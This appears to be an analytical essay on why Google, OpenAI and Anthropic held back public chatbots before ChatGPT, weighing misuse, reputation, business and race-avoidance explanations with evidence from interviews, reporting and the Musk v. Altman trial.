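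Fear of losing advertising revenue also fits some of Google's decisions much better than others. It would explain why Google was slow to offer a chatbot that answered factual questions. But neither Meena, which Google had trained for small talk, nor a chatbot that pretended to be Pluto was a substitute for a search engine, so Google could have released either without losing a noticeable number of searches.

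In 2026 Pichai said that he did not see the contest between chatbots and search as zero-sum, and that Google was doing well to offer both. His interviewer, John Collison, recalled that only a year before, many investors had believed search was finished. If chatbots turn out to do search little harm, Google's executives may have worried too much in 2021, but the worry could have influenced them just as much as if it had been correct.

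### Why OpenAI sold access to GPT-3

GPT-3 is the best test of the business explanation, because OpenAI found a way to charge for it. OpenAI gave three reasons for selling access through an API instead of publishing the weights. The income would help pay for its research, safety and policy work. The models were so expensive to run that few organisations except large companies could have used the weights. An API would also let OpenAI respond to misuse by changing or withdrawing access.

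The second reason is weaker than the other two. GPT-3 was hard to run, which was a reason to offer an API but not to withhold the weights from universities and companies that could have run it themselves.

OpenAI could not so easily have published the weights and kept its income. Anyone with enough hardware can sell access to a published model, and competition pushes the price towards the cost of running it. Soon after BLOOM, an openly published model, was released in July 2022, a company called Eteria was preparing to sell access to it for 4 cents per 1,000 tokens, while OpenAI was still charging 6 cents for its own largest model. OpenAI cut its price to 2 cents that September. It credited greater efficiency, though one customer who replied to the announcement thought that cheaper alternatives had made the cut necessary.

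OpenAI used the control that the API gave it. Before a customer's app could go live, OpenAI asked who would use it, how risky and how open-ended it was, and what the developer would do about misuse. It promised to cut off anyone who used the model for harassment, spam or astroturfing. Researchers could apply for free academic access. Tens of thousands had applied by September 2020, but OpenAI admitted very few at first. It gave priority to those who wanted to study fairness and how the model represented different groups.

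The API started as a free private test that OpenAI planned to run for two months, but the waiting list lasted 17 months, until 18 November 2021. OpenAI (2021) attributed the list's removal to better safeguards, including models that followed instructions more closely and a free filter that helped developers catch harmful text. Programmers in supported countries could then sign up and start at once. OpenAI still reviewed apps before launch and banned many kinds of content, including political campaigning, malware and anything sexual. It said its systems could not yet reliably tell acceptable adult content from harmful content.

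OpenAI probably lost sales because of its waiting list. Bakz Awan, who made YouTube videos about GPT-3, said in *OpenAI Ends GPT-3 API Waitlist* (2021) that everyone had wanted to try the model in the summer of 2020 and that OpenAI had "intentionally stunted growth by withholding it". He praised the company for giving up some revenue for more safety. But a shortage of computing power could also have caused the waiting list, and OpenAI itself had said that the models were very expensive to run.

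### Microsoft's licence and GitHub Copilot

On 22 September 2020, three months after the API opened, OpenAI (2020) announced that it had licensed GPT-3 to Microsoft for Microsoft's own products. Existing customers could continue using the API as before. According to Piedmont Exedra's *Musk v Altman day 9 Microsoft OpenAI witnesses defend evolving partnership* (2026), Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, testified that the company's licence to OpenAI's technology was exclusive, except that OpenAI kept the right to sell the technology itself.

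In September 2020, Microsoft obtained an exclusive licence to GPT-3, which gave OpenAI a business reason to keep the model's weights private, whatever it thought about misuse. The licence would have been worth little to Microsoft if Google and Amazon could download the model. OpenAI's choice to keep the weights private after that date is therefore weak evidence of how dangerous it thought the model was.

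The clearest early sign of demand came from programming. In June 2021 Microsoft released GitHub Copilot, which suggests code to programmers as they type. It used Codex, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had adapted to turn ordinary language into code. A programmer can read a suggestion, run it and throw it away if it fails, so the errors that made GPT-3 an unreliable source of facts did less damage in programming. Pichai thought this work with GitHub had given OpenAI an early signal.

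More than a year before ChatGPT, Copilot showed that a language model could be a useful product. Its users were professionals with a specific job to do, so it was much weaker evidence about whether the public would want a chatbot.

Microsoft nevertheless came to see a very big business in language models before ChatGPT existed. In April 2022, as Microsoft prepared to invest another $10 billion in OpenAI, Nadella wrote in an internal email that he did not want Microsoft to become IBM while OpenAI became the next Microsoft. GeekWire reports that Musk's lawyer presented the email at the trial. IBM had relied on Microsoft for the software in its early personal computers, and Microsoft later became the more powerful company.

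### Whether talk of safety covered commercial interest

Sceptics think OpenAI used safety as a pretext for keeping valuable technology to itself. The dates make this easy to suspect. OpenAI withheld GPT-2 in February 2019 because of possible misuse. In March it set up a capped-profit company, which limited investors' returns to a multiple of their investment and gave the rest to the nonprofit. Microsoft invested $1 billion in July. By September 2020, OpenAI was selling API access to a far more capable model and had licensed it to Microsoft. On the day the API opened, The Next Web remarked that OpenAI had once held back its text generator for fear of misuse and now wanted to sell it to businesses.

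Musk later made a version of this charge in his original lawsuit, filed in early 2024. He argued that OpenAI had kept the details of its later model GPT-4 secret for commercial reasons, not safety, as The Decoder reported. TheWrap's *After Elon Musk’s Lawsuit, No More Illusions About OpenAI* went further and described the company's early promise of openness as mainly a way to recruit staff.

OpenAI (2024) replied that it had wanted a for-profit company for a different reason, and well before GPT-2. It said its founders realised in early 2017 that the AI they hoped to build would need billions of dollars' worth of computing every year. As a nonprofit, OpenAI raised less than $45 million from Musk and a little over $90 million from everyone else. Late in 2017 Musk and the other founders agreed to create a for-profit company, but the talks failed because Musk wanted to control it, and he left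 in February 2018. OpenAI also published an email exchange in which its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, told Musk that it would make sense to become "less open" as the technology advanced, and Musk agreed.

Sutskever's 2026 testimony supports the part about computing. He said that after OpenAI's software beat a leading player of a video game in August 2017, the founders saw that they would need a much bigger computer and began discussing what he called "outlandish ideas" for paying for one. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, testified that a for-profit company was the only way to raise enough money, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026). Musk's lawyer pointed out that Stanford University had raised more than $3 billion from donors in a single year. But Stanford is an old university with many rich graduates, so the comparison does not show that a young research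 lab could have done the same.

OpenAI's reply shows that the GPT-2 episode did not lead to its change of corporate structure, but it does not rule out commercial interest as a factor in decisions about access. If anything, it places the need for money earlier, in 2017, before OpenAI had any language model worth withholding.

A better defence is that OpenAI was not using safety to conceal its commercial motive for the API, because it stated that motive openly. In June 2020 it listed income first among its three reasons, and it quoted the same passage years later in its comments to the US government on open models. Its release of the full GPT-2 is also evidence against the charge, but weak evidence, because the model had little commercial value by then.

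OpenAI had both safety and commercial reasons to offer GPT-3 through an API and keep the weights unpublished, so we cannot tell from that choice which mattered more. The waiting list and the bans on certain uses are better evidence of its motives, because they limited what OpenAI could sell. They suggest that its concern about misuse was at least partly sincere.

### What the Musk trial added

On 18 May 2026 the jury found that Musk had sued too late and did not rule on whether OpenAI had betrayed its original purpose, as Fortune explains in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026). The judge accepted the finding and dismissed his claims.

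The documents and testimony are more useful than the verdict. *‘Sideshow’ concerns and billionaire dreams* (Heath, 2026) quotes a filing by Musk's lawyers about Microsoft's investments. According to the filing, Microsoft's board first approved $2 billion in 2019 and then decided on $1 billion, hoping that the smaller sum would "press OpenAI to commercialize". Microsoft's profit was capped at 20 times its investment, a limit its finance chief described in an internal email as neither very constraining nor very altruistic. The lawyers also say that Microsoft later asked OpenAI to reach $100 million in revenue before Microsoft would commit the next $10 billion. This is one side's account, and the lawyers chose which phrases to quote. It is also hard to reconcile with Scott's testimony that Microsoft had invested without expecting profits.

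If the filing is right, Microsoft's money pushed OpenAI to release products to customers. Commercial interest could then explain why OpenAI kept its weights private, but it was also a reason to give more people access to the models. Altman testified that OpenAI could still refuse to sell something for safety reasons, and that Microsoft would then have no right to sell it either.

Messages from 2022 show that OpenAI's leaders also saw openness as a way to compete. On 1 October, Altman wrote to the board that he wanted to release a model about as capable as GPT-3 that people could run on their own computers, before the rival company Stability AI or anyone else did. In the email, which Willison (2026) reproduces from the trial evidence, he expected this to discourage others from releasing similar models and make it "harder for new efforts to get funded". In another exchange, Sutskever complained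 that OpenAI was not doing enough with open models to hurt Stability. Mira Murati, a senior colleague, saw the same competitive advantage in reaching more developers, but objected to rushing out a model within weeks because Stability was about to publish one.

Altman's email suggests that by October 2022 danger was no longer OpenAI's main reason for keeping GPT-3's weights private. Its chief executive was ready to give away a model of similar ability if that would hold back competitors. The email is weaker evidence about 2020, because OpenAI had since had more than two years to watch how people used GPT-3, and Meta and BigScience had both released models of the same size. OpenAI did not publish the model Altman described in 2022, and released ChatGPT instead.

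### Whether the API was a release

In the broad sense of the word, the API was a partial release from the start. Solaiman notes that the original GPT-3 API only let people send in text and read the result, which limited what researchers could learn about the model. Outsiders still used standard tests to work out the sizes of the models behind it. In Solaiman's survey of releases up to 2022, OpenAI was the company that most often restricted access to a model without fully closing it, while Google and DeepMind most often kept theirs closed.

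Programmers could build chatbots on GPT-3, so another company could in principle have offered the public something like ChatGPT two years early. OpenAI's rules made this difficult. A developer needed OpenAI's permission to offer such a chatbot, and OpenAI's reviewers were most wary of open-ended apps, which let users generate large amounts of text from any prompt. They preferred apps that stuck to one topic, limited the length of the text or had a person check it. A chatbot that helped students revise French could meet these conditions fairly easily, but one that would talk about anything was close to OpenAI's own description of the apps most open to misuse.

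## The view that restraint was meant to avoid a race

This explanation concerns how other labs would react to a release, whereas the earlier ones concern what a lab's own model might do to the public or to the lab. An impressive public chatbot would show competitors what was possible, and they would hurry to release their own, leaving every lab less time to make its models safe. A lab that believed this had a reason to keep its chatbot private even if it worked well and would sell.

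Nearly all the evidence for this view comes from Anthropic, which Dario Amodei and other former OpenAI employees founded in early 2021. Anthropic had a version of its chatbot Claude in 2022, months before ChatGPT was released, but did not launch it until March 2023. In February 2026, according to NDTV, Amodei told the podcaster Nikhil Kamath that the company had worried Claude would "kick off an arms race" and leave too little time to build such systems safely.

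### The prisoner's dilemma

Amodei had compared the decision to the prisoner's dilemma two years earlier, in a TIME interview that Perrigo reported in *Inside Anthropic, the AI Company Betting That Safety Can Be a Winning Strategy* (2024). In this game theory problem, each of two prisoners does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but if both betray, they end up worse off than if both had stayed silent.

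The table applies the puzzle to two labs with finished chatbots. The numbers are invented, and only their order matters. A higher number means a better result for the lab, counting both its business and its interest in AI turning out safe.

| | Lab B waits | Lab B releases |
|---|---|---|
| **Lab A waits** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
| **Lab A releases** | A gets 4, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

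If B waits, A gets 4 by releasing and 3 by waiting. If B releases, A gets 1 by releasing and nothing by waiting. Releasing is therefore better for A in both cases, and the same is true for B, so both release and get 1 when they could have had 3. If only A holds back, the race starts anyway and A loses the market to B. Anthropic similarly warned in its 2026 safety policy, in a passage quoted in the LessWrong post *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, that the world could end up worse off if one developer paused while others carried on.

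Taken literally, the prisoner's dilemma is an argument for releasing Claude, so it describes the pressure on Amodei better than it explains his decision to hold it back.

His decision makes more sense if Anthropic disliked a race enough to prefer both labs waiting over releasing its own model alone. Suppose A gets only 2, not 4, for releasing while B waits. If p is the chance that B waits, waiting now gives A an average of 3p, and releasing gives 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p. Waiting is better whenever p is above one half, so the decision depends on how much A trusts B to wait.

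The case for restraint also depends on how many rivals there are, because any one of them can start the race. Amodei told Kamath that in 2022 only "a couple of other companies" could see how powerful the models were. If each rival has an 80% chance of waiting and decides independently, the chance that all of them wait is 64% with two rivals, which is high enough to justify restraint, but 33% with five, which is too low. Restraint was therefore easier to justify in 2022 than it would be once many companies could build a good chatbot.

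Anthropic could also limit its losses by releasing Claude as soon as another lab released its own model, and Amodei says it did so. He told Perrigo that in the long run he wanted to change the incentives so that labs would no longer face the dilemma.

### When Claude existed and what Anthropic said about it

Accounts of when Anthropic trained the first version of Claude differ by several months. The earliest account, Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (8 March 2023), puts the training in the spring of 2022. Perrigo writes that Anthropic had just finished training Claude in the summer, about three months before ChatGPT's release, which would be around the end of August. Amodei wrote in 2026 only that an early version existed in 2022, before ChatGPT.

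All three can be true. Developers train a chatbot in stages and usually produce several versions, so the spring model may have been a first attempt and the summer model the one that impressed the staff. But the date matters for measuring Anthropic's restraint, because the company held Claude back for six to nine months before ChatGPT appeared if the count starts in spring, and for about three months if it starts at Perrigo's date.

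Anthropic's explanation in March 2023 was also more modest than the later ones. The company wrote that it had decided to use Claude for safety research rather than deploy it publicly, and that it had begun deploying the model once "the gap between it and the public state of the art" was smaller. It said it tried to be careful about demonstrating new capabilities because it did not want to speed up progress in them. Elsewhere in the post, it warned that competitive races could lead companies or countries to deploy AI systems that nobody should trust. All the parts of the race argument appear separately in the post, but Anthropic did not say outright that it had kept Claude private to prevent a race.

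This statement is the closest thing to evidence from the time, but it came more than three months after ChatGPT, in the month that Anthropic launched its own product. Early in 2022, Anthropic's researchers had already warned that profit and prestige would push companies to deploy large models without knowing what the models could do. Amodei therefore probably didn't invent the motive afterwards, though the earlier warning doesn't show how much it influenced the company's decision about Claude.

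Amodei's account became more definite as Anthropic grew. In 2024 he told Perrigo that he suspected waiting was right but that it was "not totally clear-cut". In 2026 he said that the decision had probably gained the world a few months, but that it had been very expensive and had probably lost Anthropic the lead among consumers. A Wall Street Journal article carried by To Vima (2026) points out that a reputation for safety was by then central to the company's brand. It also traces the founders' departure from OpenAI partly to quarrels over power and credit. Some of them had first tried to get the board to remove Sam Altman, according to a New York Times report quoted by Willison in *Before Altman's Ouster, OpenAI's Board Was Divided and Feuding* (2023). It is convenient for Amodei to say that Anthropic waited and Altman did not. His doubts from 2024 deserve more weight than his later confidence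 because they did not help the brand.

### Restraint as a costly signal

Any company can say that it cares about safety, so outsiders need some way to tell which ones mean it. In October 2023 Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner took up this problem in a policy brief for CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University that studies security and technology. They borrowed the idea of a costly signal from the study of international relations. It is a statement or action for which the sender will pay a price, in money, reputation or political support, if it fails to keep its word. They distinguished four kinds:

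- Tying hands means making a commitment in public, such as a promise to test models, so that breaking it is embarrassing.
- Sunk costs are built in from the start, as with a large investment in testing facilities.
- Installment costs fall due in the future, as when a company agrees to continuing checks on its systems.
- Reducible costs come at the beginning, but the sender can earn them back over time, for example by investing in models that are easier to interpret.

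Imbrie, Daniels and Toner classed the delay of Claude as an installment cost because Anthropic accepted that it might lose future revenue. In their view, Anthropic had shown that it was willing to avoid the "frantic corner-cutting" that ChatGPT seemed to have set off elsewhere. They thought it delayed Claude to encourage responsible habits in the industry, and that it had no plan to recover any lost revenue through a larger market share.

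The analysis has two weaknesses. First, a signal has to reach somebody, and in 2022 the public did not know that Claude existed. Second, Anthropic explained the delay only after the race had begun, in two sentences of a very long post. By then, the decision could improve people's opinion of Anthropic but could no longer reassure a rival deciding whether to wait.

The cost of the delay is also uncertain. Perrigo estimates that the delay probably lost Anthropic billions of dollars, but a signal's credibility depends on the cost the sender expects, and nobody in the summer of 2022 knew how popular a chatbot would be. The delay also benefited Anthropic. Perrigo found that many people who worked on AI safety trusted Amodei more than other executives because he had withheld Claude, and the company later raised more than $7 billion. Whatever Anthropic intended, the delay looks more like a reducible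 cost than an installment cost.

The brief caused trouble because Toner sat on OpenAI's board and had compared the company unfavourably with its closest rival. The New York Times reported that Altman complained to her about it and that she defended it as academic work. She had written it for CSET, not as an OpenAI director, to help governments judge companies' intentions. Altman's complaint is still understandable, since readers would give extra weight to criticism from one of OpenAI's own directors.

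The board dismissed Altman that November, and he was back within days. Willison notes that the directors had apparently been fighting for more than a year over issues including who should fill empty seats, so it would be a mistake to attribute the dismissal to a disagreement about Claude. Still, at least some directors thought well of Anthropic's leadership. While Altman was out, directors briefly talked to Amodei about merging the two companies under him, according to a Reuters report in Daily Sabah's *Anthropic vs. OpenAI* (2026).

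### Whether the delay achieved anything

One objection is that a delay of a few months was too short to matter. Amodei answers that it gave the world a little longer to prepare. Other labs could hardly use the extra time because they did not know they had it. Anthropic could, and Perrigo reports that it continued its internal safety tests. But Perrigo also writes that ChatGPT made regulators aware of dangers that Amodei had worried about for years. If so, keeping Claude private delayed that public warning as well as the race.

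Another objection is that Anthropic was not equipped to serve the public anyway. It had roughly 50 employees and was about a year old. Amodei told Fortune that the founders had started without knowing how or when they would make money. Benjamin Mann, a co-founder, recalled in a podcast interview transcribed as *Anthropic's Benjamin Mann* (2025) that he had to build the product team from scratch and persuade the whole company that it needed a product as well as research.

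Events after ChatGPT's release support this objection. Once OpenAI had started the race, fear of starting one was no longer a reason to wait, yet Anthropic offered only limited access to Claude for another three and a half months before launching it. Something else must explain the delay, whether further safety work or ordinary product preparation.

But a small team could have put out a rough demonstration much sooner. OpenAI released ChatGPT after about two weeks of work, though it was a larger company and had run an API for two years. And Anthropic lacked a product team partly because it didn't want to release a chatbot, and so had no need to hire people to sell one.

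Money may also have influenced the launch date. The cryptocurrency firm FTX, which had invested $500 million in Anthropic, went bankrupt on 11 November 2022. In a discussion of Anthropic's post on the Effective Altruism Forum, one reader asked what releasing Claude could achieve except to intensify the race. Another recalled that limited access had begun about two months after FTX collapsed and a month before Google invested. This timing is consistent with a need for new investors, but equally consistent with Amodei's account, because ChatGPT was released less than three weeks after FTX went bankrupt.

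The most damaging objection is that Claude helped to start the race even though Anthropic kept it private. For years this was conjecture among people who followed the two companies. Four anonymous sources familiar with the matter have since told Reuters that OpenAI heard rumours of Anthropic's chatbot in mid-November 2022, and that Altman then ordered staff to release a competing product as fast as possible. OpenAI had at one point considered launching its chat assistant in March 2023, but it might have launched earlier for other reasons.

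If they are right, Anthropic's decisions to build Claude and to withhold it had opposite effects. Withholding the chatbot delayed the race by about three months compared with a public launch at the end of August. But the rumours may have brought the race forward by three or four months compared with Claude never having been built. OpenAI heard that a rival had a chatbot, and nothing in the Reuters account suggests it also heard that the rival meant to hold it back. In terms of the table, Altman had good reason to think the other lab was about to release.

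Much of the criticism is therefore about building powerful models. Perrigo says some critics believe this adds to competitive pressure, however careful the company is afterwards. Anthropic replies that many safety problems appear only in the largest models, and that some safety methods work only on them, so a lab has to build such models to study them. Andy Matuschak, in his notes *Anthropic - Core Views on AI Safety*, found this unpersuasive because the company had not discussed its own incentives. He argued that its founders, funders and employees would all gain from moving faster, and that a promise to resist that incentive needed much more justification.

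In a later conversation, transcribed as Coconote's *Exploring AI Development and Safety*, one of the founders called it self-defeating to "nobly fail", because decisions about AI would then fall to people who cared less about safety. The founders hoped instead that a successful company could get others to copy its precautions. Mann likewise said that without a product Anthropic would lack the income and political influence its safety work required. This is a reasonable case for selling Claude, but it also weakens the case for having held it back. If influence comes from commercial success, giving up the consumer market in 2022 also hurt safety, and whether the delay was worth it depends on what those few months achieved.

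### The part of the gap this explains

Anthropic's restraint covers at most the last nine of the 34 months between Meena and ChatGPT. The company did not exist when Google declined to offer a demo of Meena, and Google did not cite the risk of provoking competitors among its reasons.

The earlier careers of Anthropic's founders also offer little evidence that fear of a race kept models private before 2022. Anthropic says members of its founding team led the effort to train GPT-3, and OpenAI began selling access to that model while Amodei was its vice president for research. Mann gave demonstrations to Microsoft that helped raise $1 billion, then helped move GPT-3 onto Microsoft's systems. He says he and the others left because safety was not OpenAI's first priority, so they may well have disliked how the company was using their work. But they did not control what OpenAI released, and by the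 time they had a model of their own to withhold, outsiders had been using GPT-3 for almost two years.

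## Why a public chatbot came in November 2022

By the autumn of 2022 OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each had a chatbot that the public could not use. By the end of March 2023 all three had launched one. If the companies had been waiting for better technology, ChatGPT should have followed soon after a technical advance. If they had instead been waiting for a reason to launch, the competition or the business should have changed while the models stayed much the same.

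### What was new in ChatGPT

Little of the technology behind ChatGPT was new. In its launch post, OpenAI (2022) called ChatGPT a sibling of InstructGPT and said it had used the same methods, with "slight differences in the data collection setup". The underlying model came from the GPT-3.5 series, which had finished training early that year. The main change was to use whole conversations as training examples. Trainers wrote new ones, playing both the user and the assistant, and OpenAI mixed these with the InstructGPT data, which it had converted into dialogue. Trainers also chatted with the model and ranked alternative replies to provide the comparisons for RLHF.

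OpenAI illustrated the result with a trick question about Christopher Columbus coming to the United States in 2015. InstructGPT answered as if the visit had happened, writing that Columbus was very excited to be there. ChatGPT replied that he had died in 1506, then described what would have surprised him if he had come.

For *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built*, Heaven (2023) interviewed four people who had worked on ChatGPT, about three months after its launch. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, said standard tests showed little difference in raw ability between ChatGPT and the earlier models, but that ChatGPT was easier to use and better at guessing what people wanted. Jan Leike said the same basic models had been available through the API for almost a year. Liam Fedus, a scientist on the project, thought the conversational data had helped a lot.

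The model improved during 2022, but this required no new discovery. Any company with a good language model could have paid people to write conversations, and Google had already collected thousands for LaMDA.

OpenAI also had a much better model, GPT-4, which it did not release until March 2023. Greg Brockman, its president, recalled in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment* that GPT-4 had finished training around August 2022. OpenAI gave the public the older model first, so it was probably not waiting only for its technology to become good enough.

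### The two-week deadline

Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said in a 2025 interview on Lenny's Podcast that OpenAI decided to make something for consumers at about the time GPT-4 finished training. The API had become frustrating because changing a model risked breaking customers' apps, and OpenAI heard about users' problems only through the developers of those apps.

A group of volunteers spent a couple of months building prototypes on GPT-4, including a bot that joined meetings and a tool for programmers. People who tried these specialised tools kept wanting to use them for other things, so the group decided to release something open-ended and see what the public did with it.

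OpenAI originally planned to release GPT-4 in early 2023 together with a few chatbots, according to three people with knowledge of the company's inner workings cited in *How ChatGPT Kicked Off an A.I. Arms Race* (Roose, 2023). In mid-November, an executive surprised the staff by telling them to release a free chatbot in two weeks, using an older model, and ChatGPT went online thirteen days later. Roose's sources said some executives feared that a rival would release a chatbot before GPT-4 was out, and thought that feedback on an old model would help improve the new one.

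People at OpenAI give a different account. Turley said that after so much prototyping, he simply declared the team would ship in 10 days. In the OpenAI Podcast's *Inside ChatGPT, AI assistants, and building at OpenAI* (2025), he and Mark Chen, the chief research officer, described the approaching holidays as a natural deadline. Brockman said he had wanted practice at serving a language model to many people before GPT-4 arrived.

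These reasons are believable, and they explain why OpenAI had a chatbot ready to release. But they do not explain why its plan changed suddenly in mid-November, since OpenAI needed feedback and practice just as much in October. The holidays explain the date better. With GPT-4 due early in the new year, late November was nearly the last chance for a useful trial.

Fear of rivals still seems the most likely reason OpenAI hurried. Roose published his account only two months after the launch, and anonymous sources later told other reporters that OpenAI had heard about Anthropic's chatbot. Turley and Brockman spoke years later for a company that would rather people believe it acted from curiosity than from fear. However, all the direct evidence about rivals comes from anonymous sources, some of whom may have contributed to both accounts.

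### Why OpenAI called it a research preview

OpenAI presented ChatGPT as a "research preview". Sandhini Agarwal, who worked on policy there, told Heaven that her colleagues saw it as a more polished version of a two-year-old technology and a way to find its faults. Fedus said they did not want to oversell it. In the launch post, OpenAI acknowledged that ChatGPT could give wrong answers that sounded right, change its answer when a user reworded the question, and sometimes follow harmful instructions. The company offered prizes of up to $500 in API credits for useful feedback.

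The label also affected how good the chatbot had to be. Schulman said the team worried most about ChatGPT making things up, but InstructGPT and similar models were already available, so the team thought it could release ChatGPT if it was more truthful and safer than those models. In what he called "limited evaluations", it seemed a bit better on both counts.

OpenAI compared ChatGPT with what people could already get, whereas Google had asked whether its chatbot met a fixed standard of safety and fairness. OpenAI's test is much easier to pass, and each release makes the next easier to justify. That comparison also depends on similar people using both products. Agarwal reasoned that GPT-3.5 had been in use for months and was known to be safe enough, but its users were mostly programmers, and OpenAI had reviewed their apps before launch. Their experience was therefore a limited guide to how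 a general audience would use an open-ended chatbot.

OpenAI tested the model before releasing it. Leike said that everyone at the company tried to make it misbehave, as did some outside groups, and that trusted users had early access. According to Stratechery, OpenAI paid about 200 people to try it, which Brockman took at the time as a sign that few would want it. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, asked the model ten hard questions and found only about five of the answers acceptable, according to the OpenAI Podcast. The night before the launch, the team was still deciding whether to go ahead.

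Leike's "everybody" was probably an exaggeration. Willison (2023) quotes a report in The Atlantic that many employees not directly involved, including some in safety roles, did not notice that ChatGPT had launched. Executives also seem not to have consulted the board of the nonprofit that controlled the company. According to the Daily Journal's *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media*, Helen Toner, then a director, testified in Musk's lawsuit that the board found out from social media. Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026) reports that another former director, Shivon Zilis, testified that the board "voiced extreme concern" about a release "without any semblance of board communication".

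Neither witness was neutral, since Toner belonged to the board that dismissed Altman in 2023, and Zilis works for one of Musk's companies and has four children with him. But both testified under oath that management did not inform the board. Executives may have thought a small preview too minor to mention, but Toner described a wider habit of leaving directors uninformed, so the silence does not prove that the executives expected little from ChatGPT.

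### Other chatbots of the same months

Google had begun its own limited release three months earlier. It announced the AI Test Kitchen app at its developer conference in May 2022 and began giving people access on 25 August, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google begins rolling out its AI Test Kitchen machine learning app* (2022). Outsiders had to wait more than three months to use the app, although Pichai later said that Google had "launched" it at the conference. The August release was open only to small groups of people in the United States who had asked for access.

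9to5Google's *Google opens AI Test Kitchen waitlist registration as gradual US rollout starts* (2022) lists the three things users could do. In "Imagine It", they named a place, and LaMDA suggested ways to explore it. In "List It", they named a goal, and LaMDA broke it into smaller tasks. "Talk About It" was a conversation about dogs.

Meta took the opposite approach that month with BlenderBot 3, which any adult in the United States could talk to freely. ZDNet's *Google opens up its experimental AI chatbot for public testing* contrasts the two and reports Meta's warning that its bot might "say things we are not proud of". The public could therefore chat with a large company's language model almost four months before ChatGPT was released. ChatGPT was both good enough to be useful and open to almost any request, whereas BlenderBot 3 was not very good and LaMDA, though probably better, was confined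 to three narrow exercises.

The exercises in AI Test Kitchen limited what Google could learn. OpenAI's volunteers had found from their prototypes that people wanted to use a language model for far more than its intended task. Google could not discover this from an exercise that let people discuss only dogs with LaMDA.

OpenAI launched ChatGPT within weeks of the failure of Meta's Galactica, which suggests that fear of embarrassment did not govern its decision. Roose reports that some OpenAI employees doubted the project because Meta's BlenderBot had flopped and the company had withdrawn Galactica after three days. They seem to have worried more that people would find ChatGPT boring than that it would cause a scandal.

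### A success that nobody planned

At drinks on the eve of the launch, Brockman predicted that ChatGPT would get at most one Twitter thread with 5,000 likes (Weise, Metz and colleagues, 2023, *Big Tech Muscles In*). Some employees bet on how many people would use it in its first week. The highest guess was 100,000, but more than a million people used it in the first five days.

Estimates of ChatGPT's growth after its release vary. Weise and colleagues write that it passed 100 million users within a few weeks, whereas two people who knew the figures told Roose that it had more than 30 million after two months. Willison, in *How ChatGPT Kicked Off an A.I. Arms Race*, trusted the lower figure more because the higher one came from a company that estimates web traffic partly from browser extensions. Even 30 million was far more than anyone at OpenAI seems to have expected.

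OpenAI's preparations support its staff's accounts of being surprised by ChatGPT's success, although people often exaggerate such surprise in hindsight. The company launched ChatGPT without a way to see past conversations, which became the first thing users asked for. It soon ran out of processors and database connections, and engineers took computing power from other projects. Brockman recalled that even the login system could not cope. Turley had planned to study the data after the holidays and then shut ChatGPT down. At the Christmas party, several weeks after the launch, Altman told staff that the excitement would fade.

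Leike told Heaven that the team still did not understand why ChatGPT had spread so quickly. Pichai regards its success as one of the surprises that consumer internet companies must expect. On Cheeky Pint he imagined another universe in which Google shipped its version of the product, perhaps nine months later. If the success was largely luck, Google's executives could not have known what they were giving up and their refusals look less foolish, which is a conclusion Pichai has an obvious interest in.

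Luck explains the size of ChatGPT's success better than it explains the demand for it. De Freitas and Shazeer had been telling colleagues at Google for years that chatbots would change how people used computers. Fedus said that a private test had given his team some confidence that people would enjoy ChatGPT. Brockman thought in hindsight that signs of demand had been visible to anyone who looked closely. He and his colleagues had missed them partly because they were using GPT-4 every day, and the older model seemed full of flaws by comparison.

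OpenAI could risk launching ChatGPT because it did not need a hit. Even a preview that attracted only a few thousand people would have supplied feedback and practice, so luck does not explain the decision to launch. Google wanted its chatbot to meet a high standard before the public could use it freely, so it had no chance of a similar lucky success until then.

### Google's change of mind

About two weeks after ChatGPT appeared, Pichai and Dean were still telling Google employees that the company had to move conservatively because of the risk to its reputation. Roose writes that Google declared a "code red", in effect a company emergency, and sped up many of its AI products. Bove (2023), in *The A.I. wars heat up as Google makes a major play*, notes that other outlets had reported the code red and connects it with the threat to Google's search engine. Neither writer says who declared it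 or what it required, so it is better evidence of the mood at Google than of any particular decision.

Pichai announced Bard, a chatbot that ran on LaMDA, on 6 February 2023, about eight weeks after that staff meeting. "Trusted testers" would use it first, and the public would follow within weeks. The next day Microsoft presented a version of its Bing search engine that used OpenAI's technology. Google told the Journal that it often reviewed its conditions for releasing products, and that because of the current excitement it wanted testers to have Bard even if the chatbot was not perfect.

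The timing of LaMDA's safety improvements suggests that safety was not the main reason Google refused to release it. Fine-tuning had more than halved the model's unsafe replies by January 2022, but Google continued to limit LaMDA to a few exercises for a small group and did not announce Bard until more than a year later.

The later evidence is much vaguer. In August 2022 Google said that the version of LaMDA in AI Test Kitchen had received "key safety improvements". It also told the Journal that LaMDA had become safer and more accurate over the years, but the report, carried by Fox Business, includes no figures. Engineers may have made real progress in the winter of 2022, but eight weeks is a short time to solve problems that Google had spent three years describing as difficult. Google itself attributed the launch to public excitement rather than better test results.

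Weise and colleagues found the same pattern across the industry in interviews with more than 80 executives and researchers and in internal documents and recordings. Large technology companies had held back because they feared rogue chatbots and legal and economic trouble, but after ChatGPT those fears mattered less to them than being first or biggest. They still considered safety, but gave it a lower priority.

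### Testing the five explanations

The table sets out what each explanation predicts about the timing and whether the prediction held.

| Reason for waiting | Prediction | OpenAI, November 2022 | Google, February 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fear of misuse | Release follows better safeguards or evidence that misuse is rare | Partly held | Unclear |
| Fear for reputation | Companies with less to lose go first, and others follow when waiting looks worse than releasing | Held for the order, not the date | Held |
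| Models unfit for the public | Release comes soon after a technical advance | Held for the year, not the month | Not supported |
| Weak business case | Release comes when a chatbot promises income or a rival threatens existing income | Failed | Held |
| Wish to avoid a race | Labs wait until a rival releases, or seems about to | Held for the date, but not as a reason for the earlier wait | Held for the date, but not as a reason for the earlier wait |

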